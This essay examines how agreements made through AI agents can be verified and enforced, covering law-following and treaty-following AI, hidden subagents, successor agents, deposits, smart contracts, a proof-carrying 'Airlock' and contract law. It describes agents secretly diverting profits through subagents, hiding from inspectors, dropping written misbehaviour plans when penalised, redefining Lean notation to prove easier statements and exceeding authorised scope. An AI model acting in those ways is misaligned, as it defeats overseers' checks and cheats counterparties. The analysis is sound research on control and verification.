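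Alder's delegate is like the football player. Suppose the delegate can share the database or withhold it, and Alder's engineers can leave it intact or fill it with junk. Alder then has four combinations to choose from. If the delegate commits to sharing, Alder loses the two combinations that involve withholding, but it can still share a database full of junk, which is as bad for Birch as getting nothing.

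### How much harm a deal can survive

Suppose engineers at both Alder and Birch can override their delegates. Even if both delegates return "share", each firm still has to decide whether to let its transfer stand or spoil it. These choices have the same payoffs as sharing and withholding in the original dilemma, so both firms spoil their data and each gets 1.

A side action with limited effects is much less destructive. Suppose the engineers can't touch the transfer, but Alder's sales team can use Birch's data to poach some of its customers. This earns Alder an extra *g* and lowers Birch's payoff by *h*. Birch expects this, so it values the deal at 3 − *h*, compared with 1 for refusing. The deal therefore leaves Birch better off as long as *h* is below 2. Spoiling the data reduces Birch's payoff by 3, which is over that limit.

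If *g* is 1 and *h* is 1.5, Alder ends up with 4 and Birch with 1.5. Birch still gains a little from the deal. If both firms can poach, each gets 3 + *g* − *h*, or 2.5, and the deal still holds as long as *h* is below 2 + *g*. Both would be better off if neither poached, but they can trade without solving that problem first.

Only harm that the deal makes possible should count towards *h*. If Alder could poach the same customers without Birch's data, Birch would suffer the loss either way, so that loss would be no reason to refuse the deal.

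Sharing less data may not help. If exchanging half as much halves both the benefit and the harm, the limit on *h* for a full exchange is still 2. Birch would do better to hold back the fields that cause more than their share of the harm, such as customers' phone numbers.

Birch may also be unsure whether Alder will take the side action. If the probability is *s*, Birch should go ahead when *s* × *h* is below 2. For example, a side action that would reduce Birch's payoff by 10 is tolerable if its probability is below 20%.

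### A profit-sharing agreement between AI developers

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe describes a case in which an AI agent takes the side action. Two leading AI developers, X and Y, are considering an agreement to split their future profits if both adopt a minimum set of safety measures. The agreement would give each developer less reason to compromise safety to get ahead of the other.

X worries that Y will build an agent whose goal is to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a subagent that secretly earns money and posts cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money might never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its portion even if it found out. X also worries that Y's agent would corrupt the courts in Y's favour, and for both reasons it doesn't sign.

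Suppose Y's business would earn $10 billion, half of which it would owe to X. If the subagent diverts $4 billion, Y reports a profit of $6 billion and pays X $3 billion. Y's shareholders end up with $7 billion instead of $5 billion, and Y's accounts are consistent with the agreement.

O'Keefe's solution relies on law-following AI, which Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes as an agent that refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. His main term requires every sufficiently advanced agent that X or Y trains, uses, benefits from or deploys to be law-following. Y couldn't escape this by renting an agent, because it would still be using it. It is less clear whether the term covers the cheque-posting subagent, which benefits Y's shareholders but arguably not Y itself. Y might also avoid the term by splitting the work of earning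 the money among several agents that are each too simple to count as "sufficiently advanced", then using an ordinary payment script to send it to shareholders.

Each firm may have a neutral third party inspect the other's agents and how they were developed. The inspector is bound by confidentiality, so neither firm learns the other's trade secrets. But the inspector faces all the difficulties of reading a neural network, and Y can choose not to mention some of its agents. The subagent in the example doesn't exist at the time of the inspection, so the inspector would have to establish that Y's main agent won't build one later.

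The firms must also instruct their agents to assume that the agreement binds the agents themselves. O'Keefe includes this because contract and agency law may not bind the agents by default, so a law-abiding agent might conclude that only Y had made promises. The instruction rules out that conclusion for agents that take orders from Y, but the subagent takes its orders from another agent, which would have to pass the instruction on.

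A more general term requires the firms to make all their agents give full effect to the agreement. Read broadly, this covers employees and contractors as well as software. It gives X a claim against Y if any of them cheats, but no new way to detect the cheating. The claim is also worth only as much as X can recover from Y, because the diverted money has already gone to the shareholders.

O'Keefe tries to protect that claim by barring either firm from using AI to its advantage in a legal dispute unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology. He worries that one firm will develop AI lawyers far better than anyone else's. This term would be hard to police because Y could consult its model in private before a hearing, and X would notice only that Y's arguments were unusually good.

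Any ambiguity in the agreement counts in favour of constraining the agents and their principals more. X would therefore probably win an argument about whether payments to Y's shareholders benefit Y. But agents may also refuse legitimate business whenever the wording is unclear.

O'Keefe expects that the agreement would probably not be watertight, and these gaps suggest he is right, but it could still help a great deal. If Y's main agent really is law-following and treats the agreement as binding, it won't build the subagent, and X doesn't have to find it. Y would have to cheat using people or simpler software, which would probably limit how much it could divert. Most of the protection therefore depends on the main agent being law-following, which is also the hardest thing for an inspector to establish. Y could even promise this in good faith and be wrong, since AI developers in 2026 have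 had agents exceed the scope they authorised.

### Agents built to follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies the same idea to states. A treaty-following agent generally obeys the state that deploys it but refuses to do anything that would violate a particular treaty.

Such agents might be more useful to states than to firms, because obedient software could make a state's promises less credible than they are now. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and may fear prosecution or sanctions. An agent that pursues only its state's interests has none of these inhibitions. They also cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that government AI agents may be much more likely to follow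 unlawful orders if nobody designs them to follow the law.

Even if a state is honest, its agents might break a treaty without orders because they judge that this would benefit the state. Other governments couldn't easily tell whether the state had ordered the violation, and might assume it had.

In the simplest version of the proposal, the agent reasons in writing before it accepts a goal or takes an action. It looks for ways the goal or plan might conflict with the treaty, finds the relevant provisions, and considers how to interpret them. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or the decisions of a tribunal set up by the treaty. It then estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, it refuses and can suggest an alternative.

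The treaty binds the state in two ways. In practice, the state can't use these agents to violate the treaty, because they won't accept orders that break it. The states remain the only parties, and the agents owe nothing to the other side. As for the law, Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that under existing rules on state responsibility, an agent's conduct can count as its state's own. They suggest that the treaty should state this explicitly and name the agents it covers. Otherwise an agent might reason that it hadn't signed the treaty and wasn't acting for anyone who had, much like the law-abiding agent in O'Keefe's example.

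All of this depends on the agent reasoning honestly about the treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies this as the proposal's technical gap, because the proposal assumes that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge much of the problem. A model's written reasoning often doesn't match the process that produced its answer. In some experiments, researchers penalised models for writing down plans to misbehave, and the models learned to leave those plans out. An agent might also choose strained interpretations of the treaty that suit its own state. Their paper concludes that today's agents are probably too unreliable for direct use in such a scheme.

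The states would also have to decide which agents the treaty covers. If it covers only agents in certain roles, a state can give the forbidden task to an agent in another department. Covering every government agent would close that gap, but the state could still use private agents and deny involvement. Private companies can't sign treaties, so each state would have to regulate them through its own laws. The treaty could encourage this by making each state answerable for every AI agent operating from its territory.

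Covering every agent may still not be enough if each agent judges only its own actions. Suppose one agent maps a foreign power grid's computer network, another writes a program that can shut down equipment, and a third schedules the program to run. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent could conclude that its own part was legal and that any violation was another agent's doing. The agents would need to assess the whole plan, which they can do only if somebody tells them what it is.

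### Showing that there is no other agent

When Birch verifies the agent that Alder has declared, it needs evidence about one program on one machine, and Alder wants to provide that evidence. To show that Alder has no other agent, Birch would need evidence about every machine Alder could use. If Alder does have another agent, it will try to hide that agent from Birch.

Suppose Alder owns 1,000 servers and is hiding an agent on one of them. An inspector who checks 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If Alder instead runs the agent on a server rented under another name, the inspector has no chance, because that server isn't among the 1,000. Alder could also launch the agent the day after the inspection.

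Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest connecting all treaty-following agents to a certified server, which could regularly compare their legal judgments with those of an independent agent. The comparisons would provide good evidence about the agents that connect to the server, but none about an agent that never does.

An imperfect search can still be useful. Suppose Birch would lose 10 if Alder had a second agent, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. The expected loss is 3, so Birch should refuse the deal. If Birch runs a search that would find such an agent half the time, and it finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7), or about 18%. The expected loss is now about 1.8, and Birch should accept. If the search would find the agent only one time in five, the probability falls only to 26%, and Birch should still refuse. But Birch may not know how good its search is, since that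 depends on hiding places it hasn't thought of.

Large operations may be easier for states to find than small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement, focusing on secret violations by states with ample resources. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, many states would struggle to hide a data centre, even underground or in a converted Bitcoin mine, because rivals could look for its electricity use or spy on it. But a state or firm may need only a few machines to run a single agent, and those are much easier to hide.

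Birch would also have to define what it was looking for. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong argues that a subagent is almost impossible to define. He asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. The best definition he has found is an intelligence that reacts to events and can plan. But an agent banned from building subagents under this definition could build something that didn't react in the way the definition specified.

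Armstrong is concerned about AI systems that get around their own restrictions. If a system may use only a certain amount of computing power to achieve a goal, it can use some of that power to build another system with the same goal and no limit. Switching off the original then achieves little. He thinks it may be more promising to limit how much influence a system has on the world, whether it acts directly or through something it has built. This doesn't require defining a subagent, although he warns that a definition of influence may also have loopholes.

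Alder and Birch could similarly agree on results. Alder would promise not to approach Birch's customers by any means, which would cover using a second agent, a salesperson or a subsidiary. Birch would then have to detect any approaches and trace them to Alder, which might be difficult because customers leave for many reasons.

Another option is to keep a second agent from getting what it would need to do harm. Birch's data could stay on a sealed machine that only the inspected agent can use, and that agent could pass on results but not customer records. Alder's other agents then couldn't use the records to poach customers. This works because the harm depends on something Birch supplies. It wouldn't help X, because Y's subagent can earn money without using anything of X's.

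### When an agent builds its own successor

Now suppose Alder and Birch have agreed to exchange data monthly for several years, and Alder's agent has permission to replace itself with a better version. The agent is then the principal and its successor is the delegate, but Birch verified only the original agent.

*Robust Delegation*, by Demski and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats acting through a successor as a special kind of principal-agent problem. The original agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor is more intelligent and more powerful, and the original has to make sure that it will pursue the original agent's goals.

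An exact copy of the agent would inherit its commitment but would be no better than the original. A better successor will find solutions that the original couldn't have found, so the original can't check them all in advance. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a route through an unfamiliar city, where the driver chooses the roads and trusts their future self to handle the details. They call this kind of trust Vingean reflection, and it is hard to explain when such trust is justified.

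Part of the difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which allows two copies of DUPOC to cooperate. Suppose Alder's agent acts only when it can prove that an action honours the deal, and is building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it tries to prove that whenever the successor finds such a proof, the action really honours the deal. But Löb's theorem lets it prove this only for actions that it can already prove acceptable, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. If it assumed that its own proof system was always right, the system would become inconsistent and could prove anything.

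An agent that trusts its successors without good reason has a different problem. If Alder's agent promises to send a file at some point, it may leave the job to its successor, which may leave it to the next one, and so on. Each expects a later one to send the file, so none of them does. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. They report that the results so far apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option that is good enough.

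A cautious agent won't necessarily build cautious successors. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the quantilizer, an agent meant to avoid extreme actions. It starts with a set of actions that are mostly safe, keeps the best few per cent, and chooses among them at random. But nothing in this procedure gives the agent a reason to build successors that work the same way. Armstrong similarly points out that an agent motivated to switch itself off has no reason to switch off its subagents.

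The agreement therefore has to cover succession explicitly. The agent could promise to build only successors that keep the deal and make the same promise about their own successors. Even then, a small chance of failure at each replacement adds up. If each successor independently keeps the commitment with probability 0.9, the chance that the commitment survives ten replacements is about 0.35, just above the one-third that Birch needs. After eleven, the chance is about 0.31, which is too low.

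States would have the same problem whenever they released a new model. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider requiring the agents that help develop a government's AI to ensure that all later models also follow the treaty. They worry that the agents would need more access and authority than most states would grant, and that granting it would be dangerous if the agents turned out to have goals of their own. Certified models could instead be locked against changes, but a state might not accept that if its rivals' models kept improving.

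Birch can protect itself more easily because the data moves in monthly instalments. It can insist on inspecting each successor before the next exchange, so a successor that passes inspection and then cheats gets only one month's data before Birch can stop. X is in a much weaker position because it gives up its chance to win the race at the start and collects its share of the profits years later, when Y's agents may be too capable for any inspector to judge.

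## Enforcing an agreement from outside the agent

Each time Alder's agent replaces itself, Birch has to inspect another program, which it may understand no better than the last one. Birch could instead control the money, data and actions that the agreement covers, without reading the agent's code. If Alder's agent can't get Birch's data until Alder's data is ready to be sent to Birch, Birch has much less need to predict what the agent will do.

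### Deposits

The simplest control is a deposit. Alder hands money to a third party, which passes it to Birch if Alder withholds its data. Alder gains 2 by cheating, so a deposit of 2 cancels the gain if the breach is always caught. If the chance of catching it is *d*, Alder expects to lose *d* times the deposit, so the deposit must be at least 2/*d*, or 2.5 when *d* is 0.8.

The judge may also take the deposit from a firm that kept its word. If this happens to an honest Alder 5% of the time, honesty costs Alder 5% of the deposit on average, so the deposit has to rise to 2/(*d* − 0.05) to deter cheating.

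| Chance of catching a breach | Deposit needed if the judge never punishes an honest firm | Deposit needed if the judge does so 5% of the time | Honest Alder's average loss in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2.11 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 2.67 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 4 | 4.44 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |

In the last row, an honest Alder ends up with 1 on average, no better than with no deal, unless Birch makes up the difference. Birch receives the money Alder forfeits, so it also has a reason to report breaches that never happened. A forfeit payable to Birch is hard for Alder to buy its way out of, but someone other than Birch must then judge whether Alder breached the agreement.

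Deposits are least practical for the breaches that are hardest to detect. In the profit-sharing agreement between two AI developers, Y's shareholders gained $2 billion when a subagent secretly diverted $4 billion to them. If X had a 10% chance of finding out, Y would have to deposit $20 billion, twice its profit.

A fixed deposit also stops deterring cheating if the gain from cheating grows large enough. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn that monitoring and penalties are inadequate when payoffs can occasionally be extreme, and they mention a $20 million loss from exploiting such an imbalance. As an alternative, they describe building in a cryptographic proof that the system has done what it was committed to do. In 2023 such a proof made a small language model 10 to 20 times slower to run, and most deployed systems relied on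 penalties instead.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract can hold the deposit without a trusted third party. It is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and typically nobody can change the program once it is running. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), one agent can commit to paying another under stated conditions by publishing such a contract, which the second agent can check. Once the money is in the contract, Alder can't get it back by rewriting its agent or giving the agent new orders.

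*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) uses smart contracts to make conditional commitments. Each player publishes a rule for responding to the other players' actions and locks up a deposit equal to the most that the rule could require the player to pay. A coordinating contract collects the rules, looks for a combination of actions consistent with all of them, makes the payments and returns what is left of the deposits.

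These rules are much simpler than the programs in a program game because they respond to the other side's actions, not its code. The data-sharing deal has only four: always share, always withhold, do the same as the other firm, or do the opposite. If both firms choose to do the same as the other, their rules are consistent with both sharing or both withholding. Both firms prefer sharing, and the theory assumes that they get it. If Alder switches to always withholding, the only consistent outcome is that both withhold, and Alder gets 1 instead of 3. Birch can't get 0 while it follows the "do the same" rule, whatever Alder does.

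Rules that respond to actions can contradict each other, as with the two shops that each promise to undercut the other, and the coordinating contract then has no combination of actions to carry out. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that this never happens if the actions have an order and no rule responds to a higher investment by others with a lower one. Suppose three firms can each pay up to 10 into a shared project, and each promises to match the average of the other two, rounded down. All three can then pay 10. If one of them decides never to pay, the average for each of the other two falls to 5, so they reduce their payments to 5. The next average is 2.5, so they pay 2, then 1, and finally 0, which leaves the firm that refused to pay with no benefit from the others' money.

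Gudmundsson and Hougaard concentrate on investments because the promised action is a payment, which the contract can make from the deposit. Sharing a database isn't a payment, and a public blockchain is a poor place to keep confidential data because anyone can read it. A smart contract could hold deposits for Alder and Birch, but it would need outside confirmation that the data had arrived.

### Who reports what happened

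*Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that smart contracts can't be used without a reliable digital connection to the facts they depend on. A service that supplies such facts is called an oracle. Cryptography can show that a report came from the oracle unaltered, but not that the report is true. If Birch's server reports that Alder's file never arrived, the contract will take Alder's deposit even if the file is on Birch's disk.

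An independent reporter removes Birch's conflict of interest, but either firm could bribe the reporter. Sun and colleagues point out that when agents keep their internals private and rely on a mediator to vouch for them, the mediator may risk nothing by taking a bribe, because no single agent can prove it lied.

The people who operate a commitment device can also profit from what they see. On a blockchain, whoever assembles the next batch of transactions can read the pending ones and insert their own before or after them. Sun and colleagues compare this to an auctioneer who plants a fake bid. Suppose the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and the bids are 100 and 60. After seeing them, the auctioneer can add a bid of 99 and collect 99 from the winner instead of 60, even though every bidder's commitment worked as designed.

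When an agreement is too vague for code to apply, a language model can act as the judge. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compares the two methods in a game where two copies of a language model each have to cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each step. Each starts with mostly one colour, so they often need each other's chips. Without a contract, a player can promise to provide chips for the other's future steps and then refuse.

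With a coded contract, the players agree which squares each will pay for, a judge model turns the agreement into a table, and the game transfers the chips automatically. With a natural-language contract, the judge rereads the whole negotiation every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move. A third kind of contract transfers points at the end of the game, so a player who needs help can offer some of its final points in return. In tests of six models, contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

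Enforcement is easier in the game than it would be for Alder and Birch. The judge can see every chip and every move, so nobody has to report anything. The contract can take only chips the player still has, and a player who has spent chips promised under a coded contract scores zero. Outside a game, no referee can confiscate everything a firm owns, so the deposit has to be in place beforehand.

### Requiring a proof before every action

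A deposit penalises a breach after it happens. Ciliberto and colleagues designed proof-carrying contracts to prevent breaches and to cover things like bookings and documents as well as money.

The agent runs inside a sealed system called the Airlock, which also holds whatever the contract places in its custody. Before signing, both parties use attestation to check which software the Airlock is running. The agent can reason and plan freely, but it can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use a tool listed in the contract. Each request must include a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and refuses the request if the proof is invalid.

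The signed contract contains *clauses*, which must hold at every moment, and a *goal*. When the agent proves it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays it from escrow without asking the client for approval. The contract also lists when the client gets a refund, such as after a missed deadline. Some conditions need judgment, such as whether a hotel is good enough. For these, the parties name an "expert" in advance, which might be a particular language model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth.

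The Airlock, not the agent, writes the statement that the agent has to prove. It keeps a record of everything relevant to the contract, such as money committed and documents sent, and the agent sees part of that record. Each tool comes with a model, which describes every state the record might pass through while the tool is running, including failures and half-finished payments. Write *C*(*s*) if the clauses hold in state *s*, and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) if the model allows the tool, given input *i*, to lead from *s* to *s′*. The agent must then prove the following:

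For every state *s* that fits what the agent can see and satisfies *C*(*s*), at least one *s′* satisfies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*), and every such *s′* also satisfies *C*(*s′*).

Because the statement covers every state that fits what the agent can see, the agent can't take advantage of facts hidden from it. The statement also requires that at least one *s′* exists. Otherwise, the clauses would hold trivially for any request the model didn't cover, because there would be no states to check.

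An agent that wrote the statement it had to prove could choose one that was easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents submitting proofs in Lean changed the notation so that the statement meant something easier.

The record may change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the Airlock keeps running its own routine, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. The agent states how many rounds of this routine its proof allows for, and the proof must hold for every state those rounds could produce. If the agent takes more rounds than it stated, its request expires.

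### The travel contract

The family from the earlier example, which hired a travel agency's agent, wants a three-night trip and a visa. It can't inspect the agent. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000 to the trip, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 to pay the agency. The goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

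The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260 because the hotel pays the agency a commission. Nobody has rated the Belvedere, so the statement the agent would have to prove is false, and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8, and books a night there for €900. The budget part of the proof only has to show that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000. The agent has €1,100 left for the other two nights.

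Next, the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to another address. The agent believes the message and asks the Airlock to send the passport there. The clause allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate, so the proof fails. The agent can't copy the passport into an email either, because it never sees the contents. When it asks for its payment before the visa arrives, the Airlock refuses again. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent can prove the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency €300.

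The Airlock blocked these requests without having to detect that the commission was a conflict of interest or that the email was fraudulent. It would have blocked the same requests from an honest agent that had made a mistake.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that the clauses hold in the Airlock's record from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. One of its assumptions is *coverage*, which means that each tool's model includes every state the tool can produce. If booking a hotel can add a €50 fee that the model leaves out, a valid proof doesn't show that the booking is within budget.

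A second theorem connects the Airlock's record to the family's bank account, which is what the family cares about. It requires *fidelity*, meaning that the record continues to match the world, and *adequacy*, meaning that if the record is true and satisfies the clauses, the family has the protection the contract was meant to give.

The Airlock can maintain fidelity for payments by recording each payment's limit before it sends the order to the payment provider. If the limit is €900, it records €900, even though the final charge may be lower. The charges therefore can't exceed the recorded total, which the clause keeps at or below €2,000. If the Airlock recorded a payment only when the charge arrived, the agent could order one booking for €900 and another for €1,200 before either appeared, and the family would pay €2,100. The method still relies on the provider to respect each limit. Similarly,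 an authentic booking confirmation shows that the hotel accepted the booking, but not that it will keep the room.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | A bug lets through a false proof that the Belvedere has a rating of 7 |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes everything the tool can do to the record | The model of the booking tool leaves out a fee |
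| Start and control | The Airlock's own routine starts the contract with the clauses satisfied and keeps them satisfied | The routine starts the refund too late to meet the deadline |
| Execution integrity | The action that runs is the one the Airlock checked | Someone changes the price after the Airlock has accepted the proof |
| Fidelity | The record stays true of the world | The provider charges more than the limit it was given |
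| Adequacy | A true record that satisfies the clauses guarantees the intended protection | There are two payment providers, and the clause caps each at €2,000 instead of capping the total |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds another way onto the internet and books a hotel itself |

With isolation, the guarantees apply to every agent, including a malicious one, because none of the assumptions depends on the agent's goals. The agency could replace its agent with a different model halfway through, and the family wouldn't have to check anything again. This avoids the problem of swapped agents and unreliable successors, at least for actions that go through the Airlock. But execution integrity still depends on attestation, which has weaknesses when the other side owns the machine.

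Another theorem shows that once the contract starts, it can end with the payment, which requires the goal to have been met, or with the refund procedure, but never with both. If there is a deadline, one of these procedures begins by then. The contract may never start, for example because the escrow didn't arrive. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the bank completes the transfer or that the agent books a hotel.

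Ciliberto and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean. That makes mistakes in the mathematics unlikely, but it can't show that a real payment provider respects its limits.

### Comparison with written policies

Many safeguards check an agent's requests against a written policy. FORGE, for example, applies logical rules about what has happened so far and independently decides whether to allow the next action. Such a monitor can stop even a malicious agent from breaking the rules. But somebody has to work out in advance which rules will keep the family within its budget.

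In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, an agent has to book three nights for no more than €2,000 in total. The policy limits each night to €600, which keeps the total at or below €1,800 but rules out one night at €900 and two at €500, which would cost €1,900. A proof-carrying contract allows that combination because the agent only has to prove that each booking keeps the total within €2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues show that any safe rule based on the same information permits only actions that the agent could in principle justify with a proof. When no program can decide which actions those are, a monitor that always gives an answer has to reject some safe ones.

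The designers made this comparison themselves, and their system has little advantage on the travel contract because a monitor could add up the bookings and check that the total is at most €2,000. Proofs would be more useful for contracts whose exact rule nobody can write down, but the agent may also struggle to find proofs for those contracts.

### What the principals still control

The travel contract binds the family only for the €300 in escrow. The family can spend another €5,000 on the trip with its own credit card, because the budget clause covers only payments made through the Airlock.

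The agency can't collect the €300 without arranging the trip, and its agent can't misuse the passport. But an agency employee who learns the family's travel dates could sell them to the Belvedere. The dates could also leak if the agent's model ran on an outside company's servers, because that company would receive everything the agent sees. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties decide beforehand whether the company may have this information and, if it may not, run the model on a machine that keeps it private.

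Alder and Birch could use custody to exchange their data. Each would place its database in an Airlock, which would release both only after an agreed expert had tested them. Alder could still submit a database full of junk, which would pass the test with probability *m*. Alder would get 5 if the junk passed and 1 if it failed, because failure would cancel the deal. Its expected payoff from submitting junk would therefore be 1 + 4*m*, which is no more than the 3 it gets from an honest exchange if *m* is at most 1/2.

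This standard is much easier to meet than catching a breach afterwards. Suppose the test detects junk only 40% of the time. With custody, Alder must also put down a deposit of 1, which it forfeits if its database fails. If it supplies junk, it then gets 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, an average of 3. If Alder instead received Birch's data immediately and somebody had a 40% chance of detecting the junk later, the deposit would have to be 5.

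After the exchange, each firm has the other's data on its own machines, where the Airlock no longer protects it. Preventing side actions such as poaching customers would require keeping the data sealed in the Airlock permanently.

### Writing contracts and finding proofs

The Airlock enforces the contract as written, even if the parties meant something else. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agent could satisfy every clause and arrange a useless trip. They propose using other AI agents to draft contracts, explain them in plain language and look for bad outcomes that the clauses allow. The family could then refuse to sign a contract that allows mismatched dates. Tested templates would also help, because many contracts involve the same kinds of payment and booking.

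An expert is another weak point. If a language model rates hotels from photos and reviews, a hotel can write its description to get a higher rating from it. The parties can test the expert on misleading examples beforehand and limit how often the agent may consult it. But the proofs can only confirm that the expert gave the hotel an 8, not that the rating is accurate.

Even an honest agent may be unable to act, because no general method can decide every statement the Airlock might require, and a proof that exists may take too long to find. The Airlock then does nothing, so no clause is broken, but the family may not get its trip. The agent can leave the search for proofs to a specialised program, and ready-made results about common tools can reduce many proofs to simple arithmetic.

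Nobody yet knows how often agents would get stuck. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the practical evaluation to future work, which they say should measure whether contracts capture what people intended, whether agents find the proofs in time, and whether the total overhead is acceptable compared with that of other safeguards. They want it to report completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that refused every request would allow no violations. So far, their system covers only one agent under one contract.

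### Enforcing harmful agreements

A device that makes promises reliable can also make threats reliable. Suppose a criminal steals Birch's data and puts it in a smart contract or an Airlock that will publish it on Friday unless Birch pays. Birch would normally hope the criminal would back down, since publishing the data earns nothing, but the criminal can't back down if nobody can stop the release.

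Two firms could also use deposits to fix prices, with each forfeiting its deposit if it undercuts the other. Courts generally refuse to enforce such agreements, but a smart contract would enforce them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that better cooperation between agents may disadvantage those left out, such as people less able to use the technology.

Even the parties to an agreement may not benefit equally. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperating. They expect agents to compete to commit first, and perhaps to block the other side's messages so that its commitments arrive too late. In the data-sharing deal, Alder might commit to sharing only half the time, as in the unfair equilibrium of the commitment folk theorem, and leave Birch to choose between payoffs of 1.5 and 1.

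Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts could need extra approval or public disclosure before an Airlock runs them. But in their design anyone can host an Airlock, so a criminal or a cartel could use one whose operator requires neither.

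## When the law holds the principal to what the agent agreed

An Airlock or a smart contract controls only what the parties have put into it, but a legal contract binds Alder as a whole. If Alder owes Birch usable data and an engineer fills the database with junk, Alder has broken its contract, even if its agent did exactly what the inspected code required. A legal contract can therefore cover side actions that Birch could never find by reading code. But Alder's software made the deal, and software isn't a legal person, so a court first needs a reason to treat the promise as Alder's.

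### How software makes a contract for its user

American law treats the software as a tool. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for US states to adopt. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. According to the official comments, the intention that a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. If Alder's computer automatically orders more stock when supplies run low, the order is Alder's, and by the same logic, so is a deal that Alder's negotiating agent makes.

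The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of the common law on people who act for others, reaches a similar result. It requires a legal agent to be a person, so a computer program such as Alder's "agent" can't be one. It treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, and if the program malfunctions, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool.

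Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. The drafters of the Uniform Act assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions, but they foresaw programs that would learn and rewrite those instructions, and expected courts to adapt.

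In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers such systems. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) distinguishes attribution from liability. Attribution establishes that a promise was Alder's, while other law determines what Alder owes for breaking it.

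A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but companies can put similar rules in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for this purpose. As of May 2026, the European Law Institute had not approved them.

Some legislatures also bar defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. California's statute AB 316 has applied this rule since January 2026 to anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

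### When the code amounts to a promise

Birch can learn how Alder's agent will behave by reading its code, but this doesn't mean Alder has promised anything. Under the Model Law, a contract's terms can consist of computer code, but UNCITRAL warns that code often just carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. If Alder published a copy of DUPOC, a court might treat it as an offer to share with anyone who provably shares, or as software that Alder was free to replace. The firms could avoid this doubt by first signing a short agreement that each owes the other its data once both programs return "share".

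Until then, Alder usually owes nothing, because the common law generally lets a party withdraw an offer before the other side accepts it. Contract law therefore does little to stop Alder from swapping its agent between Birch's inspection and the deal. A swap after both programs have returned "share" doesn't cancel Alder's duty, whatever the new agent does.

Since Alder can make a swap in seconds, the exact timing may matter. Under the Uniform Act, Alder receives a message once it enters a system Alder uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if nobody has read it. But Birch may still have to prove when that happened.

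The firms also have to choose their attribution procedure carefully. If they agree that only the program Birch inspected, identified by its hash, can make promises for Alder, then Alder could swap the program, take Birch's data and claim that the new program's promise wasn't Alder's. Birch would be safer if any message signed with Alder's cryptographic key bound Alder, and if running a different program were itself a breach.

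### When the agent exceeds its instructions

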